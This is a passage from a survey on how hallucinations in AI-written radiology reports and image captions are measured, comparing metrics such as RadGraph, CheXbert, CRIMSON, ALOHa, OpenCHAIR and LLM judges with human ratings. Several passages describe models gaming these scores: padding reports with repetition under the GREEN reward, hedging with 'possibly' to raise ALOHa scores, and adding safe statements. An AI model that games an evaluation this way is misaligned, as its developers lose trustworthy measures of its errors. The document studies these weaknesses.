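The reference is less reliable for radiology reports than for summaries. A summary is checked against the text the model read, but a model's radiology report is checked against one radiologist's account of the image. If the radiologist left out a minor finding and the model correctly reports it, the metric wrongly flags it as fabricated. Schwartz, Ropp and colleagues (2026) point out in *RadRef* that comparing the two reports also can't reveal a finding that both omit.

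### Adding locations and relations

RadGraph keeps more of the report. It is a model that turns a report into a graph, with findings and body parts as points and the relations between them as links. The review *Vision-language models for medical report generation and visual question answering* explains the score. A point matches if both reports have the same words with the same type, and a link matches if its two ends and its type are the same. The score averages the two results:

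$$\text{RadGraph F1}=\tfrac{1}{2}\left(F1_{\text{points}}+F1_{\text{links}}\right)$$

A natural graph of "small left pleural effusion" has four points, one for each word, and three links: "small" describes "effusion", "left" describes "pleural", and the effusion is located in the pleural space. If a model writes "right" instead of "left", three of the four points and two of the three links still match. The score is the average of 0.75 and 0.67, or about 0.71.

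RadGraph F1 does drop when the model names the wrong side. But it also drops to 0.71 if the model writes "minor" instead of "small", because again one point and one link fail to match. A harmless synonym therefore gets the same penalty as a potentially dangerous mistake. In a long report, either would lower the score only slightly.

The four scores have different combinations of gaps:

| | CHAIR | Entity precision | CheXbert F1 | RadGraph F1 |
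|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it looks for | 80 kinds of object | names of seven types | 14 findings | findings and body parts that its model recognises |
| What it checks against | object outlines and human captions | the source document | a radiologist's report | a radiologist's report |
| Can catch an invention outside a fixed list | no | yes, if it has a name | no | yes |
| Registers a wrong relation | no | no | no | yes, if it is in the graph |
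| Handles "no" and "not" | no | no | yes | yes |

Both X-ray scores are still in use. *Radiology Report Generation with Layer-Wise Anatomical Attention* (2025) calls RadGraph F1 the current standard for clinical grounding, and *CogRad* (2026) reports both scores as measures of clinical accuracy.

### Do the scores agree with radiologists?

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this on model-written reports in *RadEval*. They used 208 passages from radiologists' reports and three machine-written versions of each, for 624 versions in all. Radiologists counted the errors in each version and marked which were clinically significant.

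Xu and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how consistently the score and the error counts put pairs of reports in the same order. In the table, a positive number means reports with higher scores tended to have fewer significant errors. SRR-BERT works like CheXbert but with 55 labels, and *GREEN* (2024) introduced a score that uses a language model to find and classify errors.

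| Score | τ | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GREEN | 0.18 | 0.12 to 0.25 |
| SRR-BERT | 0.13 | 0.07 to 0.19 |
| RadGraph F1 | 0.01 | −0.05 to 0.07 |
| CheXbert F1 | −0.07 | −0.14 to −0.01 |

RadGraph F1 showed no relationship with the error counts, and reports with a higher CheXbert F1 had slightly more errors. SRR-BERT, which uses a longer list of labels, did better, but it is also a different model, so the extra labels may not be the whole reason.

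CheXbert did much better when Xu and colleagues compared only versions of the same passage and counted only omitted findings, with a τ of 0.50, twice GREEN's. For invented findings, wrong locations and wrong severity, not even the three best scores had a τ clearly above zero. The labels can show that a report left out a pneumonia, but they are little help in finding fabrications.

Older results look better for these metrics. The usual test set, ReXVal, has 50 X-rays with four candidate reports each, and six radiologists counted the errors. In *CRIMSON*, Baharoon, Heintz and colleagues (2026) calculated τ separately for the four sets of candidates. It ranged from 0.41 to 0.64 for RadGraph and from 0.18 to 0.46 for CheXbert. However, the candidates are real reports about other patients, not machine-written ones. The test's designers chose them because they scored highly on one of four automatic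 metrics.

Length also distorts these comparisons. Schwartz and colleagues found that on ReXVal the number of errors correlates with the length of the report alone at 0.55. A score that simply preferred shorter reports would therefore look about as good as RadGraph. To remove differences between patients, they compared only reports on the same X-ray and counted how often each score preferred the one with fewer errors, leaving out ties:

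| Score | Invented findings | Omitted findings |
|---|---|---|
| CheXbert F1 | 56.2% | 63.6% |
| RadGraph F1 | 67.2% | 49.7% |
| GREEN | 71.4% | 68.5% |
| CRIMSON | 77.7% | 68.7% |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% |

CheXbert's result for invented findings is not clearly better than guessing, and neither is RadGraph's for omissions. The CheXbert result fits what Xu and colleagues found. This may be because radiologists mostly report common findings, which tend to have labels, while a false statement can be about anything.

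RadGraph's advantage on invented findings did not carry over to machine-written reports. Schwartz and colleagues had two radiologists mark the errors in 100 such reports. On invented findings, RadGraph F1 agreed with the two readers' rankings 42.9% and 57.7% of the time, and CheXbert F1 agreed 48.5% and 60.8% of the time. None of these figures is clearly different from chance. CRIMSON reached about 76% for both readers. The sample is small and the readers often disagreed, but a higher RadGraph F1 or CheXbert F1 score is poor evidence that a model fabricates less.

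### What newer report metrics change

CRIMSON, the metric by Baharoon and colleagues, uses a language model to list the abnormal findings in both reports and weights each by its importance. An urgent finding counts 1, and a harmless change normal for the patient's age counts 0. CheXbert and CHAIR have no such weights, so CHAIR penalizes an invented knife and an invented spoon equally.

CRIMSON also reduces the credit for a finding with a wrong detail. If a finding has weight *w* and one significant error such as the wrong side, it earns

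$$w\cdot\frac{w}{w+0.5}$$

This score is 0.67 out of 1 for an urgent pneumothorax reported on the wrong side, and CheXbert would give full credit. Even 0.67 seems too high for a mistake that could lead someone to operate on the healthy side.

Baharoon and colleagues wrote 30 test cases in which three radiologists agreed on how the reports should rank. CRIMSON passed all 30, CheXbert 8 and RadGraph 5. CheXbert and RadGraph failed all three cases about location. The cases illustrate principles that the researchers had built into CRIMSON, so its perfect score proves little, but the other two metrics' failures are informative.

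*RadMatch* (Corbière, Machado and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to extract the findings from each report, including normal ones, and then match them in a separate step. Fixed rules and the language model then grade each match on ten properties, including side, severity, size and change since an earlier scan. On the 624 reports from Xu and colleagues, the count of significant errors reached a τ of 0.52, more than twice the best earlier score. Radiologists who reviewed RadMatch's decisions on 60 other studies confirmed 93.6% of the errors it counted, but only 75 of the 100 it had called significant.

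Scores that use a language model can still be gamed. Corbière and colleagues report that when other researchers used GREEN as a training reward, it favoured reports up to 2.5 times as long, mostly because of repetition. GREEN divides the number of matched findings by that number plus the number of significant errors, so repeating a correct finding can reduce the effect of an error, just as repeated mentions of a real dog lower CHAIRi. RadMatch counts only errors, so padding a report doesn't improve its score.

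Counting errors this way also catches fabrications that a short list would miss. Corbière and colleagues found that Merlin, a model that describes CT scans, reported a hysterectomy (removal of the womb) in 86% of scans whose reference report described a prostate. Another model, CT-CHAT, reported atelectasis (partial collapse of the lung) in 49% of scans whose reference didn't mention it. A list of common chest findings would include atelectasis but not hysterectomy.

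RadRef, the metric by Schwartz and colleagues, keeps a list of 69 findings but doesn't use the radiologist's report. One vision-language model estimates from the X-ray how likely each finding is, another adds evidence from its own descriptions, and the metric compares these estimates with the report being scored. It can therefore detect an omission that the radiologist also made. But it doesn't score side, severity or change over time, and it can't directly score a finding outside its list. When Schwartz and colleagues replaced the 69 findings with 62 terms from a standard medical vocabulary, the metric's agreement with radiologists on omitted findings fell from 70.2% to 55.7%.

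## Do open-vocabulary metrics close the gaps?

Open-vocabulary metrics only partly close the gaps. They have no fixed word list, so they can detect an invented accordion or fountain that CHAIR would ignore. But their references are still incomplete, and most of these metrics check only objects. Metrics that check whole statements also cover colours, numbers and relations, but they depend on judge models, which often disagree with people.

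### ALOHa: matching by meaning

ALOHa replaces CHAIR's word list with a language model and its exact matching with a similarity measure. GPT-3.5 lists the visible objects in the caption with their adjectives. It is instructed to leave out sounds and emotions, write "possibly" after objects the caption presents as uncertain, and keep alternatives such as "fork or knife" together. GPT-3.5 also lists the objects in the human captions of the same image. The reference list combines these with the objects that a detector trained on COCO finds in the image.

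The next step prevents some unfair penalties. If a human caption mentions a white shirt, ALOHa puts both "white shirt" and "shirt" on the reference list, so a model that writes only "shirt" is not penalized. ALOHa keeps the adjectives in the model's own caption, so "purple shirt" is not reduced to "shirt". It ignores any object the caption marks as uncertain, and for "fork or knife" it keeps the better-scoring option.

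ALOHa then uses S-BERT, a model that turns text into lists of numbers, to measure how similar each object in the caption is to each reference object. A similarity of 1 means the same phrase and 0 means unrelated. ALOHa pairs the two lists one to one, choosing the pairing with the highest total similarity. If *m*(*c*) is the reference object paired with caption object *c*, the caption's score is

$$\text{ALOHa}=\min_{c}\ \text{similarity}\big(c,\,m(c)\big)$$

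A caption's score is its lowest object score rather than the average, so several correct objects can't make up for an invented one. But a longer caption has more chances to include a low-scoring object, so the score depends on length, much as CHAIRs does.

Suppose a photograph shows a dog on a couch with a blanket, and a model writes, "A puppy and a cat on a sofa." With made-up similarities, the comparison might look like this:

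| | dog | couch | blanket |
|---|---|---|---|
| puppy | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| cat | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| sofa | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.4 |

The best of the six possible pairings matches puppy with dog, sofa with couch and cat with blanket, for a total of 0.8 + 0.9 + 0.3 = 2.0. The next best matches cat with dog and puppy with blanket, for a total of 1.7. The cat therefore scores 0.3, and so does the whole caption. If each object could be matched with its closest reference, the cat would score 0.6 because cats and dogs are similar. One-to-one matching prevents this because dog is already matched with puppy.

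This safeguard weakens if the reference has several words for the same thing. In an example from *ALOHa*, the captions of one street scene produce "person", "couple", "pedestrian" and "motorcyclist". If the reference in the worked example contained both "dog" and "pet", the invented "cat" could match whichever of the two was left over.

ALOHa's rule about uncertainty is fair to a cautious captioning model, and CHAIR has no similar rule. But a model trained to improve its ALOHa score could learn to write "possibly" before every doubtful object.

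### How much more does ALOHa find?

The ALOHa researchers tested the metric on HAT, a set of 400 test captions that four captioning systems wrote for COCO photographs. They first hired crowd workers to mark the wrong words, but the labels weren't good enough, so trained experts marked the test captions instead. The results were:

| Metric | Localisation accuracy | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
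| CHAIR | 6.70 | 36.85 |
| ALOHa | 20.30 | 48.62 |
| CLIPScore | n/a | 40.10 |
| RefCLIPScore | n/a | 48.40 |
| Guessing | n/a | 33.75 |

The average precision for guessing equals the share of captions that contain an error, so about 135 of the 400 captions contain one. ALOHa located an error in about 27 of these and CHAIR in about 9, but ALOHa still failed to locate an error in four out of five faulty captions. RefCLIPScore separated faulty captions from correct ones about as well as ALOHa without extracting any objects, although it can't show which word is wrong.

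Localisation accuracy is low partly because the experts marked every kind of error in the test, including wrong actions and numbers. In one caption, an arrow on a sign points in different directions, and in another, a cat is on top of a small chair. Neither ALOHa nor CHAIR can locate these errors because the errors involve directions and relations. ALOHa located 45% of the errors on nocaps-FOIL, where every planted error is an object.

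GPT-3.5 found 98.6% of the objects in the reference captions, and only about 3% of the objects it listed were not there, so its extraction of objects from captions is not the main weakness. These rare mistakes can still hide an error. In one case, it added a "dining table" that was not in the reference captions, and a caption's wrong "round wooden table" matched it with a score of 0.74.

Similarity causes more trouble, because a wrong object can be very similar to the right one. ALOHa gives "electric guitar" a high score when the reference has an acoustic guitar. It also gives "tall building" a score of 0.59 in two captions, one that the experts marked as correct and one where the building has a single storey, so no cut-off can separate them. ALOHa compares the phrase with the words in the reference, which don't mention the building's height.

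A true statement can also score low if the references don't mention it. One caption correctly describes a cloudy sky that the references leave out, and the phrase scores 0.45. In their examples, the researchers treat scores of 0.5 or less as likely fabrications, so this would be a false alarm. In another correct caption, the language model extracts "sun" from "sunny day", and "sun" scores 0.36.

ALOHa's results also depend on the language model it uses. Its average precision fell from 48.62 with GPT-3.5 to 41.48 with Claude Instant and 38.70 with the open model Koala. ALOHa lost half to two-thirds of its advantage over guessing, although localisation accuracy rose slightly with both replacements. ALOHa scores are therefore comparable only if they come from the same language model.

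### OpenCHAIR: images made from captions

ALOHa still needs photographs that people have already captioned. Ben-Kish and colleagues avoided this by starting with the captions and generating the images. They gave COCO captions to the language model Llama-2, which wrote similar ones with different objects. They kept the captions containing rare objects and used these as examples for a second round, which produced 5,000 captions. The image generator Stable Diffusion XL then made one image for each caption. The researchers checked the results and removed the 3% of images that didn't match their captions or were of poor quality.

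OpenCHAIR scores a captioning model by having it describe each picture. A parser picks out the nouns for physical things from the description, and Llama-2 answers whether an image with the original caption contains each one. The score is the share of objects that get a "no", excluding the less than 2% that get an unclear answer.

Llama-2 never receives the picture. One original caption in Ben-Kish and colleagues' dataset reads, "A green emerald is perched on a rock in a cave." If the generator also drew a pool of water and a captioning model correctly mentions it, Llama-2 may well answer "no", because the original caption mentions only the emerald, the rock and the cave. The caption is a sparse reference because it specifies what the generator should include but not everything the generator adds.

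Ben-Kish and colleagues checked OpenCHAIR's decisions by hand for the same four captioning models as in their audit of CHAIR, with 428 objects from each. Added together, the results are:

| | OpenCHAIR: present | OpenCHAIR: fabricated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Really present | 1,346 | 167 | 1,513 |
| Really fabricated | 2 | 197 | 199 |
| Total | 1,348 | 364 | 1,712 |

OpenCHAIR missed only 2 of the 199 fabricated objects. But 46% of its flags (167 of 364) were wrong, compared with 21% of CHAIR's. Overall, 90.1% of its decisions were correct, compared with 98.7% of CHAIR's.

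OpenCHAIR nevertheless has the higher balanced accuracy, because that measure gives real and fabricated objects equal weight, however many there are of each. OpenCHAIR accepted 89% of the real objects and flagged 99% of the fabricated ones, an average of 94%. CHAIR accepted 99.5% and flagged 69%, an average of 84%. OpenCHAIR's 167 false alarms were only 11% of the 1,513 real objects, whereas CHAIR's 14 misses were 31% of the 45 fabricated ones.

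Balanced accuracy is a reasonable measure if missing a fabrication is much worse than raising a false alarm, for example when a person will check every flag. It is misleading if a reader takes the flags as a count of fabrications. The two audits also used different images and objects, so they don't show how the metrics would compare on the same captions.

The false alarms nearly double the apparent fabrication rate:

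| Captioning model | Flagged by OpenCHAIR | Really fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| BLIP-Large | 17.5% | 7.2% |
| OFA-Large | 21.3% | 11.0% |
| BLIP-2 | 22.4% | 12.6% |
| GIT-Base | 23.8% | 15.7% |

OpenCHAIR still ranks the four models correctly, because it wrongly flags a similar share of each model's real objects, between 10% and 12%. That probably wouldn't hold if one model wrote much longer descriptions, because it would name more real details that the original caption leaves out, and OpenCHAIR would count many of them as fabricated.

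A constant false-alarm rate also makes improvements look smaller. With the audit's error rates, a model that never invented anything would still score about 11%. Training with MOCHa lowered BLIP-Large's OpenCHAIR score by 5% in relative terms. Corrected for those error rates, the true rates would be about 9.3% before training and 8.3% after, a relative drop of about 11%. MOCHa's gains may therefore carry over to unlisted objects somewhat better than the raw scores suggest. This correction assumes that MOCHa didn't change how often OpenCHAIR raises false alarms.

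### CCEval: CHAIR's ratios with a different reader

*HallE-Control* (Zhai, Yang and colleagues, 2023) made a smaller change. Its metric, CCEval, keeps CHAIRi and CHAIRs but uses 100 images from Visual Genome, whose annotators named many more kinds of object than COCO's. A model describes each image in detail, then GPT-4 extracts the objects from the description and identifies those that match nothing in the annotations. CCEval also reports coverage and the average length and number of objects per description.

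Zhai and colleagues compared four models on CHAIR and CCEval:

| Model | CHAIR: CHAIRs | Average words | CCEval: CHAIRs | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP-7B | 1.4% | 2.3 | 72.0% | 108.4 |
| LLaVA-7B | 24.1% | 42.5 | 72.0% | 92.3 |
| Shikra-7B | 59.1% | 91.2 | 83.0% | 109.4 |
| LLaVA-13B | 60.6% | 90.2 | 79.0% | 108.0 |

InstructBLIP scored almost perfectly on CHAIR because it wrote two words per image. On CCEval, its descriptions were as long as the other models' and its advantage disappeared. Most of that change must come from length rather than GPT-4's wider vocabulary. For Shikra and LLaVA-13B, which already wrote about 90 words, CHAIRs rose by about 20 points on CCEval. Different images, slightly longer texts and unlisted objects could all have contributed.

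With 100 images, a CHAIRs of 72% has a margin of error of about nine points, so CCEval doesn't clearly separate the four models. CCEval also counts a real object as fabricated if the annotations don't contain a match for it. When Nguyen and colleagues used CCEval in 2026, they took additional objects from written descriptions to reduce this problem. In their test, training lowered InstructBLIP's CHAIRi on Visual Genome from 22.3% to 15.6%.

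CCEval uses GPT-4, which can recognise words that are missing from CHAIR's list, but it measures only whether objects exist. *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (Mickus, Savelli and colleagues, 2026) similarly describes ALOHa as still restricted to errors about objects. THRONE has this limit too.

### Checking every statement

To catch a wrong colour or action, a metric has to check more than nouns. Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Robust Hyper-Detailed Image Captioning*, have GPT-4o split a caption into statements that are each either true or false. For example, "A house has a red roof and a chimney" becomes one statement about the roof and one about the chimney. GPT-4o then judges each statement using both the image and a reference caption. If it accepts *T* statements and rejects *F*, the score is

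$$\text{factuality}=\frac{T}{T+F}$$

The earlier photograph shows one man walking a black dog. The caption "Two men and a white dog" might become three statements: there are two men, there is a dog, and the dog is white. Only the second is true, so the caption should score 1/3, but CHAIR finds no error in it.

Tri-HE does something similar with triplets, but it gives its judge a scene graph instead of the image. Giving the judge the image helps when the reference is incomplete, because the judge can then accept a correct mention of a cloudy sky that the reference leaves out.

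Lee and colleagues also tested whether it helps to ask about details separately. They had people check the objects in long captions written by LLaVA-NeXT, then compared ways of detecting the invented ones. Guessing would score 50. The model's confidence when it wrote each word scored 57.5, and an object detector scored 61.5. Giving LLaVA-NeXT the image again and asking only whether the object was in it scored 81.4. The model could therefore detect many of the objects it had invented when asked about them without the caption.

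To test the whole metric, Lee and colleagues took captions from DOCCI, a dataset of detailed human descriptions, and made versions with planted errors. The average scores were:

| Caption | ALOHa | Statement checking |
|---|---|---|
| No planted error | 36.2 | 62.8 |
| Object errors | 31.5 | 52.3 |
| Attribute errors | 34.3 | 60.9 |
| Relation errors | 36.9 | 51.9 |

ALOHa's score rises slightly when the captions contain relation errors. Statement checking gives lower scores to all three kinds of faulty caption, with a drop of nearly 11 points for relation errors but only about two for attribute errors. The small drop for attributes is a serious weakness because attribute errors are common in real descriptions. The drops depend on how many statements each planted error affects, so the table doesn't give a detection rate for each type.

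The captions without planted errors score only 62.8, meaning that GPT-4o rejected, on average, more than a third of their statements. Many of these rejections are probably false alarms, though some of the human descriptions may contain mistakes. As with OpenCHAIR, a difference between two captions' scores can be informative even when the scores are far from the true rate.

The score also depends on how GPT-4o splits a caption into statements. An invented red umbrella with a wooden handle may count as three false statements, while an invented umbrella with no further detail counts as only one. A model can also raise its score by adding safe statements, such as that the photograph shows an outdoor scene.

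Lee and colleagues measure coverage separately, with questions about the image that a reader should be able to answer from the caption alone. *A Glance Is All You Need* (2026) uses the same overall design, with GPT-4o to check the statements and human-verified questions to measure coverage. In one example, captions from three methods answer the same 20 of 23 questions but differ greatly in length and in the share of true statements, which an object count alone could not have shown.

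The table below summarises what each metric can register. "Yes" means that the design covers the error, not that the metric always catches it.

| Error | CHAIR | ALOHa | OpenCHAIR | CCEval | Statement checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented object on CHAIR's list | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Invented object not on the list | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Similar object, such as a duck for a goose | no | weakly, because the words are similar | yes | depends on how GPT-4 matches them | yes |
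| Wrong colour or material | no | partly, if the adjective is attached to the object | no | no | yes, but with little effect on the score in Lee and colleagues' test |
| Wrong number | no | no | no | no | yes, but judges are weak at it |
| Wrong action or position | no | no | no | no | yes |

### How well do judge models agree with people?

The last column of the table is only as reliable as the judge. Saito and colleagues ran the broadest test of judges, using their large set of sentences that people had marked as correct or incorrect. They gave each judge one sentence and its image and asked for a score from 0 to 100. The table shows how well these scores separated correct sentences from incorrect ones, where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect separation. The average covers eight captioning models, four of which appear in the table.

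| Judge | ShareGPT's captions | GPT-4o's | GPT-5's | Gemini-3-Pro's | Average of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.8 | 58.2 | 55.9 | 58.9 | 65.9 |
| Llama-4 (400B) | 81.1 | 71.9 | 65.1 | 53.0 | 72.1 |
| GPT-5 | 85.4 | 72.3 | 69.8 | 60.4 | 77.9 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 85.2 | 80.7 | 75.8 | 54.2 | 79.8 |

The best judges are useful for captions from an older model such as ShareGPT's, but they do much worse on captions from newer models, whose remaining errors are subtler. No judge scored above 62.2 on Gemini-3-Pro's captions. These judges date from 2025 or earlier. Newer ones may well be better, but they will also have to check captions from better models.

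Saito and colleagues found that models are too lenient when they judge their own captions. GPT-4o scored only 58.2 as a judge of its own captions, while Gemini-3-Pro scored 80.7 on the same ones. Gemini-3-Pro scored 54.2 on its own captions, but this is less clear evidence because every other judge also did poorly on them. Still, researchers who use the same model to write and judge descriptions will probably underestimate its errors.

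GPT-4o has the lowest average in the table, and it is the judge in both statement-checking metrics described above. In those metrics, it judges shorter statements and has a reference caption, which should make the task easier, so its accuracy may be higher. But its results on whole sentences are a good reason to compare its judgments with human ones before relying on its scores.

The judges also gave higher scores to sentences from the beginning of a caption, whether or not those sentences were true. The researchers hadn't given them each sentence's position. Opening sentences tend to be general, and the judges may score that style higher. This bias could make late text look less truthful than it is. CHAIR may exaggerate the same pattern because it falsely flags closing remarks. So if CHAIR and a judge model both show more fabrication towards the end of a caption, their agreement is weaker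 evidence than it seems.

Judges were especially poor at spotting wrong numbers and directions, such as which way a person is facing. Even when Saito and colleagues told four models that a sentence contained an error and asked them to mark it, the best, Llama-4 (400B), located only 24.2% of the wrong passages on average. That test did not include GPT-5 or Gemini-3-Pro.

Averaging two judges usually helps a little. Llama-4 (109B) and GPT-5-mini together did better than either alone on captions from seven of the eight models. But the pair still reached only 57.9 on Gemini-3-Pro's captions.

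No judge is best for every kind of image. In *Seeing Clearly without Training* (2026), people labelled 100 answers about satellite and aerial images as fabricated or not, and three models judged the same answers. The table includes kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when agreement is perfect.

| Judge | Same label as people | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95% | 0.89 |
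| Qwen3-max | 75% | 0.50 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 67% | 0.32 |

Gemini-3-Pro was the best judge on average in Saito and colleagues' test but is the worst of the three here. With 100 answers, the gap between it and Qwen3-max could be due to chance, but GPT-5.2's lead could not. The choice of judge can therefore greatly change a model's apparent fabrication rate. It can also change which errors appear most common, as happened when the Tri-HE researchers replaced GPT-4 with Llama 3.3.

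Judges do worse when they have to identify the type of error. Mickus and colleagues collected 20,000 answers to questions about images, using datasets chosen to provoke mistakes with images such as three-legged cats, and had three people check each answer. The researchers then had Gemma 3 (27B), an open model, label each answer as an invention, a wrong description, misread text, a wrong count, another error or no error. They counted its label as correct if at least one of the three people had chosen it. Gemma 3 correctly labeled about 66% of the answers in which people had deliberately written errors, but only 46% to 57% of the answers from five vision-language models.

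*Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026* (Vázquez, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a competition on the same data, in which 27 teams built systems to mark the wrong passages in an answer. The organisers measured overlap as the number of characters marked by both the system and the people, divided by the number marked by either. The best systems averaged 0.51 across four languages. Marking too much text can't alone explain this score, because systems left 31% to 46% of the answers unmarked, while people left only 16% to 26% unmarked. This suggests that many systems missed whole errors.

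Small differences between detectors mean little in such a test. Vázquez and colleagues report that the team ranked first at labelling errors in English could have placed anywhere from first to tenth with a different sample of answers.

Mickus and colleagues found that human annotators also often disagreed about whether an answer contained a fabrication and where the fabrication began and ended. They agreed more on errors that people had written deliberately than on errors from models, probably because the deliberate errors were clearer. A judge can't match every annotator when the annotators disagree, so some of the gap between judges and people comes from unclear cases rather than poor vision.
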